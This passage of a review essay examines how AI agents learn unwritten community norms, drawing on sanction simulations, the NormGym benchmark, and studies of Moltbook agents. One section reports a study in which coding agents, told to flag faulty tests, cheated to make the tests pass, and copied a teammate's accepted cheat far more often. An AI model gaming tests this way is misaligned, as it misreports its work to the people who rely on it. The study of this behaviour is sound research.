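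Two further experiments let the population change. In the first, agents died and novices replaced them. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, because every agent demonstrated it constantly. Obligations disappeared even when agents lived for 600 steps. A novice could learn a cleaner's duties only from the one other cleaner. Agents that were unsure of a duty also often abandoned it halfway, which left even less for the next novice to observe.

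In the second, three learners started with no norms. They tried out possible rules, watched each other's experiments and took them as evidence, and came to agree on a shared set of norms, many of which served no purpose. In a community with many AI newcomers, the newcomers could similarly teach one another a custom that none of the community's members ever held.

### Learning from public sanctions

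A second approach infers rules only from what agents punish, not from what they give up. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents can zap each other with a beam. One hit freezes the victim for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards takes away points. Whenever one agent is in range of another, zapping counts as disapproval and not zapping counts as approval.

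Every agent gets a record of all these events, including the scene just before each one. It uses this record to train its own classifier to predict whether the group would zap. The agent receives a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts disapproval, and a larger penalty for zapping when it doesn't. Each agent therefore learns to punish what the others punish, and to avoid being punished.

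Vinitsky and colleagues tested this in two games, with 20 runs of one and ten of the other. In the first, berries come in three colours and grow faster when most bushes are the same colour, so all the agents gain if they plant one colour. Half the agents prefer red and half prefer green, and all of them prefer eating to planting. In the second, apples grow only if the agents concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution. In both games, groups with the classifier coordinated better and earned more than groups without it, even after subtracting the penalties for being zapped.

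In some runs of the berry game, however, the group settled on blue, which no agent preferred. If agents happened to plant blue early and zapped those who weren't planting, their classifiers learned the pattern and reinforced it. An observer could learn such a norm perfectly from the sanctions but wrongly infer that any agent wanted it.

Counting silence as approval seems risky given the wheat example, because at an enforcement rate of 0.1, nine out of ten violations would be recorded as approved. The method partly avoids this problem by giving punished and unpunished events equal weight in training. The classifier then flags a scene if it is more typical of punished events than of unpunished ones, however rare punishment is. The newcomer at the field could make the same comparison by checking whether players who leave bare soil are rebuked more often than players who replant. As with the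 classifiers trained on balanced samples of Reddit comments, a flag does not mean that such acts are usually punished.

Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop the classifiers from learning after 50 million steps. When the classifiers kept learning in the pollution game, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. The cause is uncertain. One possibility is that once the agents stopped misbehaving, the classifiers had no more examples of punished behaviour and lost the ability to recognise it, which allowed it to return. Another is that some agents kept zapping at random after the others had begun to cooperate, which trained the classifiers to treat cooperation as punishable. Freezing a classifier prevents both problems, but it then cannot adapt if the custom changes.

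Agents that learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves did better than agents with no classifier, but worse than agents with the full public record of sanctions. Many Minecraft moderators deal with offenders in private, so newcomers there have even less evidence to learn from than these agents did.

Other features of the games made learning easier than it would be on a server. Agents take on the colour of whatever they last planted or cleaned, and turn grey when they eat, so a single image shows who has been working. A Minecraft player who fails to replant looks the same as everyone else. The zaps were more ambiguous, because agents also zapped rivals to get to the berries first. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may at first have learned something as simple as zapping anyone who might compete for a visible berry, which is not really a norm. The study also followed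 groups that developed norms from scratch, so it did not test how well an outsider would learn an existing norm.

### Completing a pattern from precedent

The agents in these simulations start with no knowledge of human customs, whereas *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) starts with agents that already know a great deal. Leibo and colleagues propose that people decide what to do much as a language model continues a text, by producing a likely continuation of the situation they are in. In effect, a person asks what someone like them does in a situation like this one, and answers from a lifetime of examples.

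In this theory, a convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. A norm is behaviour that people encourage through a conventional pattern of sanctions that holds among strangers, not just within a family. Norms are explicit if people can state them as rules and implicit if they can't, like how close to stand to somebody in conversation. A moderator's sense of what suits a community usually combines both, drawing on written rules, common sense and memories of how people handled earlier disruptions.

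Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* that people hold explicit norms in mind while they deliberate, as a language model uses instructions in its prompt. In their account, people learn implicit norms through experience and store them in long-term memory, as a model stores patterns from its training data in its internal settings.

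At the wheat field, an agent of this kind would start with a well-informed prior instead of three equally likely rules, and it wouldn't need a researcher to list the possible rules. Its training data probably includes many discussions of Minecraft, so it might replant without having seen anybody do so. The 2024 paper gives a similar example, in which a cleaning robot can throw away a sweet wrapper but put aside a mobile phone because a language model can already predict which of them is likely to belong to someone.

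The same knowledge is a handicap where local custom is unusual. Newcomers to the DC comics wiki who expected the Marvel wiki's rules were relying on precedent from a different community. Prior knowledge also makes it difficult to tell whether such an agent has learned a community's norm or already knew it. *Reading the Room* (2026) deals with this by testing language models on 48 arbitrary norms they could not have known in advance, such as writing more than 400 words.

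Leibo and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that their theory explains human norms more simply than theories in which people maximise a reward. In those theories the modeller has to choose the rewards, and small changes to them may alter the results dramatically. This is a fair criticism of simulations in which the designers decide how much agents gain from punishing. However, when Vinitsky and colleagues tried another set of bonuses and penalties in the pollution game, the benefit of the classifier shrank only slightly. A modeller who uses a language model also has to make an important choice about what text to train it on. Oldenburg and Tan's error rates show how often an agent misreads a community in their small world, and a simple explanation of human behaviour does not provide such an estimate for a new community.

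### Silly rules

Some customs have no practical purpose that an outsider could work out. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule "silly" if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, as with most dress codes. They stress that such rules can matter a great deal to the people who follow them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day on their arrows, use only dark feathers, and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine hunting trips that ethnographers recorded, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine. An AI system that learned the craft by working out what makes an arrow fly would leave out the smoke and use feathers of any colour. Using bright feathers would offend people, because they belong to women's work on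 ritual ornaments. One man did use bright feathers and made his arrows far too long, and the others mocked him. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard the mockery as better evidence of a rule than the uselessness of the practice, although the uselessness is also a clue.

Silly rules may also help members of a group estimate how many of the others are willing to punish violations. In the same paper's model, members don't know this number, and they leave if they think it is too low. Each interaction under a silly rule gives them another chance to learn about it, with nothing at stake. The simulations made groups of 100 agents wrongly doubt that enough members would punish violations. Groups with many silly rules survived this better, as long as the rules took little effort to maintain. When the rules took a lot of effort, groups with many of them quickly collapsed.

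A newcomer could use the same method. If a server expects everyone to greet new arrivals, the newcomer can count how often anyone complains about a missing greeting and use that as a first guess at how often people enforce the wheat rule. The guess depends on people enforcing both rules equally. The model assumes they do, because its punishers punish every violation, but World of Warcraft players were thought much more likely to face sanctions for ninja looting than for harassing the opposing faction.

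Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, found another possible benefit. Their agents collect berries, one kind of which is poisonous. The poison takes effect only after 100 steps, by which time an agent has eaten so many other berries that it cannot tell which one was to blame. The researchers compared three conditions:

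1. With no rules, agents gained nothing by punishing one another. They never learned to avoid the poison.
2. With an important rule, any agent that ate the poisonous berry changed colour in the eyes of the others, who earned points for punishing it. Agents learned to avoid the poison, and the group ended up better off despite the cost of punishment.
3. With an added silly rule, eating one particular harmless berry had the same consequences.

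Groups with the silly rule earned more than groups with only the important rule, but only in the middle of training. When Köster and colleagues divided the training into ten periods, the difference was statistically significant in the fourth, fifth and sixth, and only in the fourth and fifth after correcting for ten comparisons. They suggest that a second taboo leads to more violations early on, which gives agents more practice at punishing. Agents therefore become skilled at it sooner, and reliable punishment then teaches everyone to avoid the poisonous berry. Tests of single agents in an empty room supported this explanation, as those trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish an offender and more reluctant to approach the poisonous berry.

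The skill of punishing carries over from one norm to another because chasing an offender is the same task whatever the offence, but agents had to learn to avoid each forbidden berry separately. Something similar probably holds for newcomers to a server, who can recognise a rebuke from their experience on other servers but still have to find out what provokes one on the new server.

The experiment is less informative about how to discover a rule, because Köster and colleagues decided which berries were taboo and the game marked every offender automatically. The game also gave agents a generous reward for punishing offenders. On most servers, people have to notice the offence themselves and get no reward for speaking up.

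### What asking and experimenting can settle

The newcomer can reduce some uncertainties by continuing to watch, but that won't break the tie between R and A as long as everyone replants. Harvesting without replanting could break it. If A is true and nobody objects, it would take about 30 such harvests, at an enforcement rate of 0.1, to bring the probability of R below 0.05 when R and A are the only possibilities considered. Each of these harvests would leave a field bare and, if R is true, violate the rule.

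Testing whether harvesting is allowed at all does less damage, because the newcomer can replant each time. But if harvesting is forbidden and members rebuke only 2 percent of violations, there is an 82 percent chance that ten tests will draw no rebuke. The newcomer would then have offended up to ten people and become more confident that harvesting is allowed. Taking a single stalk would do less harm, but people would also be less likely to notice it, so the lack of a rebuke would be weaker evidence.

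Asking about a rule usually takes far less effort than inferring it from behaviour. Suppose a member who is asked whether visitors may harvest and replant gives the correct answer nine times out of ten. A single "yes", which takes somebody a few seconds to give, then counts as much against F as about 21 unrebuked harvests at an enforcement rate of 0.1, or 109 at a rate of 0.02.

The figure of nine in ten may be too high. People can be mistaken about what others accept, just as the landlords underestimated one another's tolerance of unmarried couples. Members may also recite the written rule instead of the one they follow. And if Leibo and colleagues are right about implicit norms, members consistently enforce some customs that they cannot put into words. In those cases, it may help to describe a specific situation and ask whether it would bother anyone.

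The enforcement rate is harder to ask about, since members may never have thought about how often they let violations pass. Informal rules about how to punish vary substantially between societies, according to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, so experience of one community is an unreliable guide to another. If a server logs who harvested what, a moderator could estimate the rate by comparing the log with the complaints. Without a log, the newcomer should repeat the calculation with several plausible rates and avoid acting on a conclusion that holds for only one of them.

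Customs also change, and a learner that assumes they don't becomes harder to correct as it sees more. After ten unrebuked harvests at an enforcement rate of 0.1, one rebuke to a player who replanted is enough to make F the most likely rule, but after a hundred it takes four rebukes. If the members have now banned harvesting, it would take an average of 40 more violations to produce those four. The learner can give less weight to old observations, but then it has less evidence.

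Language models can start with outdated norms before they observe any behaviour. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* points out that children's stories, which researchers have used to teach machines normal behaviour, may contain parenting norms that go out of fashion after 10 or 20 years. Asking about the norms again from time to time is an easy remedy.

When members disagree, they have no single custom. Suppose half of them think harvesting is forbidden and half think it is always fine, and the first half rebuke a tenth of the harvests they see. If each harvest has one witness, about five in a hundred will draw a rebuke. A newcomer who considers only F, R and A, and assumes an enforcement rate of 0.1, would conclude with 99 percent confidence that harvesting is forbidden, because five rebukes are too many to be stray. Oldenburg and Tan's learner could make the same error, since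 it assumes that everyone shares the same norms.

It would help to add a fourth hypothesis, that members are divided, and to ask several people instead of one. The newcomer would still not know whose view to follow. But for a particular field, the newcomer can leave the wheat alone until the owner logs in, and then ask the owner.

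## NormGym and agent networks: can AI newcomers learn local norms?

Companies now deploy language models as agents that act for people online, and researchers have begun to test whether these agents can work out an unfamiliar community's norms for themselves. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated community. Its norms are much easier for a newcomer to learn than those of a Minecraft server, because every violation draws an immediate sanction that everyone can see.

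### How NormGym works

NormGym is a grid of cells laid out like a public place, such as a café or a library. Six to ten agents move around it one cell at a time to run errands, such as taking a seat and then leaving. Each agent's orange, green or blue shirt shows its social group. A language model or a human participant controls one agent, the newcomer, and simple planning programs control the others.

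Each community has one of 50 hidden norms. Li and colleagues made these arbitrary, like the silly rules in earlier simulations, so that a model could not know them from its training. The norms belong to four families:

| Family | Norms | What they govern | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Where agents may go | Nobody may leave through the bottom door |
| Procedure | 11 | How or when an agent may move | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
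| Coordination | 16 | How agents queue at a counter | The queue goes one step left, then straight back |
| Allocation | 11 | Who gets a shared resource | Each group sits in its own part of the room |

The software lets agents break these norms, unlike coded rules. When an agent breaks one, a red X appears beside it for one step. The newcomer loses 20 points for each of its own violations and earns 10 for each of its two goals. It loses only 0.1 points per step, so a detour that avoids a violation is always worth taking.

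Each trial has two stages:

1. Learning. The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café. At every step it chooses a move and writes down what it currently believes the norm to be. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so there are violations to see.
2. Testing. The newcomer keeps its final belief and can no longer revise it. It runs three new errands in the café and three in a place it has never visited. The shortest route always breaks the norm. The newcomer passes a test only if it reaches both goals without a violation.

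### Working out which door to use

The café has doors on the left, right and bottom. Suppose the hidden norm is that nobody may leave through the bottom one. Nine of the 50 norms concern doors: three require everyone to use a particular door, three ban a particular door, and three assign each group its own door.

An agent in an orange shirt leaves through the left door, and no red X appears. Since every violation draws this sanction, the exit rules out five of the nine norms: everyone must use the bottom door, everyone must use the right door, no one may use the left door, and the two norms that assign the orange group to a different door. A blue agent then leaves through the right door without an X, which rules out a ban on the right door and a requirement that everyone use the left one.

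Two possibilities remain. Either the bottom door is banned, or orange agents must leave by the left door, green by the bottom and blue by the right. A green agent then leaves by the left door without an X, which rules out the second possibility.

A careful observer could therefore learn this norm from three compliant exits without seeing a sanction. The newcomer at the wheat field, where most violations went unrebuked, needed far more observations. The models in NormGym did not have the list of 50 norms, so they also had to come up with the right rule themselves. But they could infer far more from the absence of a sanction than they could on a real server.

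In the tests for this norm, the newcomer has to sit at the bottom right, where the banned door is the nearest exit. A newcomer that has learned the norm walks to another door, while one that has learned something else, such as a rule about queues, will probably take the nearest exit and fail.

### How well the models did

The table gives the percentage of tests that each newcomer passed. The columns for the four families refer to the café.

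| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All, café | All, new place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best human for each norm | 100 | 100 | 88 | 67 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

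Four smaller models each passed at most 3.3 percent of the café tests. Claude Opus 5 reached 95.7 percent of its goals in the café, so it failed mainly by breaking norms on the way. GPT-5.6 Sol did more than twice as well when Li and colleagues told it the norm, which shows it had much more trouble finding the norm than following it.

The models' scores fell only slightly in new places, so what they had learned applied beyond the café. Differences between models are less certain because each model had one learning period per norm. The belief it ended with affected all six tests, so a single lucky or unlucky guess could count several times.

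The human figure overstates how well a typical person did, because Li and colleagues reported only the best performance on each norm. They recruited 50 people and gave each of them two norms from a random selection of 25, so each norm had about four attempts. If each person had a 41 percent chance of succeeding, at least one of four would succeed about 88 percent of the time. The average participant might therefore have done worse than Claude Opus 5. Li and colleagues say they included people only to check that the tasks were solvable, and the figure shows that they were for most of the norms tested.

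Li and colleagues also trained simpler agents from scratch by trial and error, for a million steps on each norm. One type reached every goal in the café when violations and collisions were not penalized. With penalties, it reached only 10.7 percent of its goals, and in about a fifth of the tests it only waited. An agent that stands still can avoid violations without having learned the norm, so NormGym requires agents to finish the errand as well to pass.

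Nobody seems to have published NormGym scores for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between agents that use computers, GPT-6 Astra passed 28.7 percent of the tasks, compared with 25.2 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 24.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That improvement is modest and the benchmark tests a different skill, so the result is a poor guide to how well GPT-6 Astra would learn norms.

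### Why 173 moves changed nothing

Li and colleagues examined what the models learned from by having GPT-5.6 Sol rate the accuracy of every written belief from 1 to 7. The accuracy of the stronger models' beliefs rose quickly during the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models kept breaking norms. Beliefs improved most after a model's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after compliant behaviour. But most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

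In one trial, GPT-5.6 Sol believed from step 40 to step 96 that agents must not move within six cells of anyone from another group. During that time, other agents made 173 such moves, and none drew a red X. The instructions said that any violation carried a penalty, so any one of these moves should have refuted the belief. The model revised the belief only when it received a penalty itself.

This is a clear failure, but the general comparison exaggerates how badly the models use other agents' behaviour. When the newcomer broke a norm, its prompt included a written notice, and a record of the violation stayed in its memory. When another agent broke one, the only sign was a red X in that step's picture. The newcomer's memory kept the other agents' recent positions but not their sanctions. Some of the difference may therefore come from how well the models read pictures and what the software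 stored in memory. A fairer test would give the models a written record of everyone's sanctions.

Compliant moves are also so common that even a perfect observer would learn nothing new from most of them. In the door example, another hundred exits after the first three would not have improved the observer's belief. A small average change after compliant behaviour is therefore weaker evidence than the 173 ignored moves.

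The ratings also have weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol rated its own beliefs as well as those of competing models. Thirty people checked a sample and agreed with about 70 percent of its ratings, but they saw its score and reasons first.

Even successful models often inferred norms that did not exist. Li and colleagues split the models' final beliefs into separate rules and found that 43 percent of Claude Opus 5's rules were spurious. In one trial it correctly described how agents queued, but wrongly added that they had to leave by a certain route and keep out of several areas. Oldenburg and Tan's rule-learning program made similar mistakes. An imaginary ban may only make an agent take a longer route in NormGym, but on a server the agent might rebuke people for breaking it.

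### Copying habits along with norms

An agent can pass these tests by imitating others without understanding what they would punish. To check for this, Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had passed every test and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, either using the same door or pausing after every step. Nobody sanctioned agents that didn't follow the habit.

GPT-5.6 Sol still passed every test for six of the eight norms but did worse on the other two, which both banned a door. The main text says the model never mistook the habit for the norm, but the appendix describes a similar error. When the bottom door was banned, the model inferred rules about queueing and right of way from the pauses and missed the ban. The check also covered only one model and norms it had already mastered, so it cannot show whether imitation explains success or failure on the rest.

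*Reading the Room*, which shares two authors with NormGym, found much more indiscriminate copying. In its experiments, a newcomer discusses exam questions with two other agents, which refuse to share their reasoning unless the newcomer's message follows their hidden norm. For example, the norm might be to include a smiley face. One agent might also write in lower case, but the agents refuse only if the newcomer leaves out the smiley.

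The small model that played the newcomer could have a second model revise its messages to fit the community. The better these second models followed the norm, the more they also copied the irrelevant habits. They kept copying under a 200-word limit, even though a habit such as opening with a sonnet left little room for the answer. Accuracy and compliance with the norm both fell steeply in nearly every set-up.

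Some of this copying is unsurprising, because one of the methods told the model to make the newcomer's messages consistent with the other agents' transcripts. But models also copied habits, to a lesser extent, when the method directed their attention to refusals. The models were mostly smaller than the best ones in NormGym, which may explain why they were less selective.

### Training helped only a little

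Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The most successful method taught it both to choose permitted moves and to judge whether another agent's move broke the norm. It became much better at both, and its accuracy in judging moves rose from 53.4 to 83.6 percent, where guessing would score 50 percent.

In the full NormGym test, however, the model passed only seven of 51 trials (13.7 percent), with three trials for each of 17 norms. It had passed none before training. Its beliefs still hardly changed in response to other agents' actions. It had learned to recognise violations in prepared examples, but it did not use that skill to learn a new norm as events unfolded. A larger model might do better, but Li and colleagues did not train one.

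### Cheating after a teammate's cheat

In a different setting, other agents' behaviour can strongly affect language models. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test no correct program could pass. The instructions told every agent to report any problem it could not solve as specified, and not to write code specially to satisfy the tests. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing a program that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

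In the first of 17 experiments, 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's work. The record labeled a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. These agents all used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but every OpenAI model in the study was more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test every time.

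The label seems to have worked partly as permission. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. But permission cannot explain why most agents copied the cheat even when the record labelled it "rejected". Agents could also learn from the cheat how to pass a test that honest work could not.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the agents who then saw the cheats, 34 percent cheated. This figure is harder to interpret because the experiment apparently had no comparison group. Agents with no cheat to copy sometimes cheated even more often if they were told in the instructions that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted.

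Warnings worked best before a cheat had been accepted. After an honest teammate warned the others in the team's chat, 20 percent cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, but 82 percent did if it was marked as accepted. Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Over four rounds, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent, but it ended at only 12 percent in networks where honest agents posted warnings.

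The influence did not always last. On a second problem in these networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a different experiment, among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent, respectively.

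### Swayed by others without learning from them

Both studies tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and together they show that the same model can be influenced by others' behavior in one setting but fail to learn from it in another. In Vaid's experiments, seeing a teammate's cheat accepted made the model more likely to cheat. In NormGym, it kept its belief despite 173 moves that contradicted it.

The different demands of the two tasks help explain this apparent paradox. Vaid's agents could simply read a teammate's code and reuse the idea, which immediately helped them pass the test. To learn a norm in NormGym, an agent has to remember what others did, notice that nothing happened to them, and work out which rules this excludes. Following the norm then usually makes its errand longer.

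Vaid's agents also did not have to discover the rule, because it was in their instructions. They were like a newcomer to Tibia who reads that bots are forbidden and then sees them everywhere. If people who had looked at the code had labelled the cheating as accepted, agents could reasonably have inferred that the rule in use allowed it. But the label came from an automatic check, and agents had been told that it meant only that the code passed the visible tests. Vaid compares the result to Cialdini and colleagues' littering experiments.

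The audit result worries me more than the effect of the "accepted" label. Two-thirds of the agents that read about a teammate's penalty for the cheat still copied it. An AI newcomer on a Minecraft server might similarly see someone rebuked for taking wheat and learn only that taking wheat is a quick way to get food.

Models that are good at inferring norms may also be less likely to copy others' cheating. Claude Opus 5 did best in NormGym, and its successor was the only model that never cheated. But these are different models, and Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Testing the same set of models on both tasks would help settle this.

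### Norms among agents on Moltbook

In NormGym, researchers set the agents' payoffs. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) criticizes earlier simulations for doing the same, because they show that language models can sustain norms but not what would matter to the models if nobody had set a payoff. Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents post and people are only supposed to watch, has no such payoff. It opened in January 2026, and Meta bought it that March, according to *Governance by Design* (2026).

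For *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million posts by 148,000 agents from Moltbook's first month. The site has forums called submolts, which resemble subreddits. In each of the 189 submolts with at least 100 posts, a program grouped posts by similarity. A language model then read the ten most typical posts in each group and decided whether they followed a norm. It found a clear norm in 406 of the 861 groups, and 69 percent of these submolts had at least one such group.

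These figures measure shared templates. The instructions to the judging model define a norm as a structured format that members consistently use, such as listing an item, its price and its condition. They do not require the model to check whether anyone would object to a post in another format. By Bicchieri's definition, agents that all use a template out of habit, or because their owners gave them the same instructions, are not following a norm. The model also received only the most typical posts from each group, which were bound to resemble one another.

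Feng and colleagues checked the judge against posts from a token-trading system called mbc-20, which made up 57 percent of the data. Each of these posts contains a line of code that a program can detect. Nearly all posts contained the code in groups where the judge described a trading format, and almost none did in other groups. This confirms that the judge can recognise a template. But agents may have used this template only because the trading system would not process anything else.

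The objections in the study are closer to a test of norms. The trading posts spread into 47 submolts devoted to other subjects. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the trading system in submolts that were not about trading, and classified 305 of them as complaints. One agent wrote that its feed was "90% JSON blobs", meaning machine-readable code. Complaints appeared in 21 of the 30 submolts that had received trading posts and discussed the system, and in 30 of the 60 that discussed it without having received any.

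Unlike a template, the complaints express disapproval. However, they were general posts about spam, and Feng and colleagues did not show that they were directed at the offenders or affected them. It is also hard to call a complaint enforcement of a submolt's norms when that submolt had received no trading posts. Language models are trained on many human complaints about spam, so these agents could have objected without learning anything about the local community.

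Feng and colleagues also analyzed formats and complaints about trading posts separately. They did not check whether agents objected when somebody broke a submolt's own format. That check could distinguish norms from templates.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked at replies instead and found that posts containing instructions drew a larger share of cautionary replies than other posts. But they classified both by keyword. A post counted as giving instructions if it contained a word such as "use" or "should", and a reply counted as enforcing a norm if it contained a word such as "unsafe" or "risky". A friendly discussion of computer security could easily meet both conditions even if no one had broken a norm.

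### Do Moltbook's agents adapt to their community?

If agents learn from one another's reactions, their behaviour should change as they take part. Feng and colleagues report that, for 71 percent of the agents they examined, posts matched the agent's description of its own interests less closely after its most popular post than before it. They attribute this to the reward of being upvoted. But they also found that agents generally drifted from their stated interests over their first week, so some of the change would probably have happened without the upvotes. Agents that joined the flood of trading posts in February would also have drifted, whatever their interests were.

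Other studies give more reason for doubt. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found no robust sign that Moltbook's agents were adapting to their community. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that votes carried little information and that agents rarely argued. It traces much of the agents' behaviour to the platform's instruction files. Strict limits in these files changed their behaviour overnight, while they largely ignored softer guidance. A format shared by a whole submolt could therefore come from a file that every agent had read.

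*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) points out that what looks like a community of agents may be a group of bots that a few people control. Likewise, when an agent objects to spam, its owner might have told it to write the objection.

A better test would follow agents that join a submolt with an established format. Agents that use the format from their first post may have copied it or received it in their instructions. The evidence that agents had learned a norm would be much stronger if they got the format wrong, drew an objection and then changed, while similar agents that drew no objection did not change.
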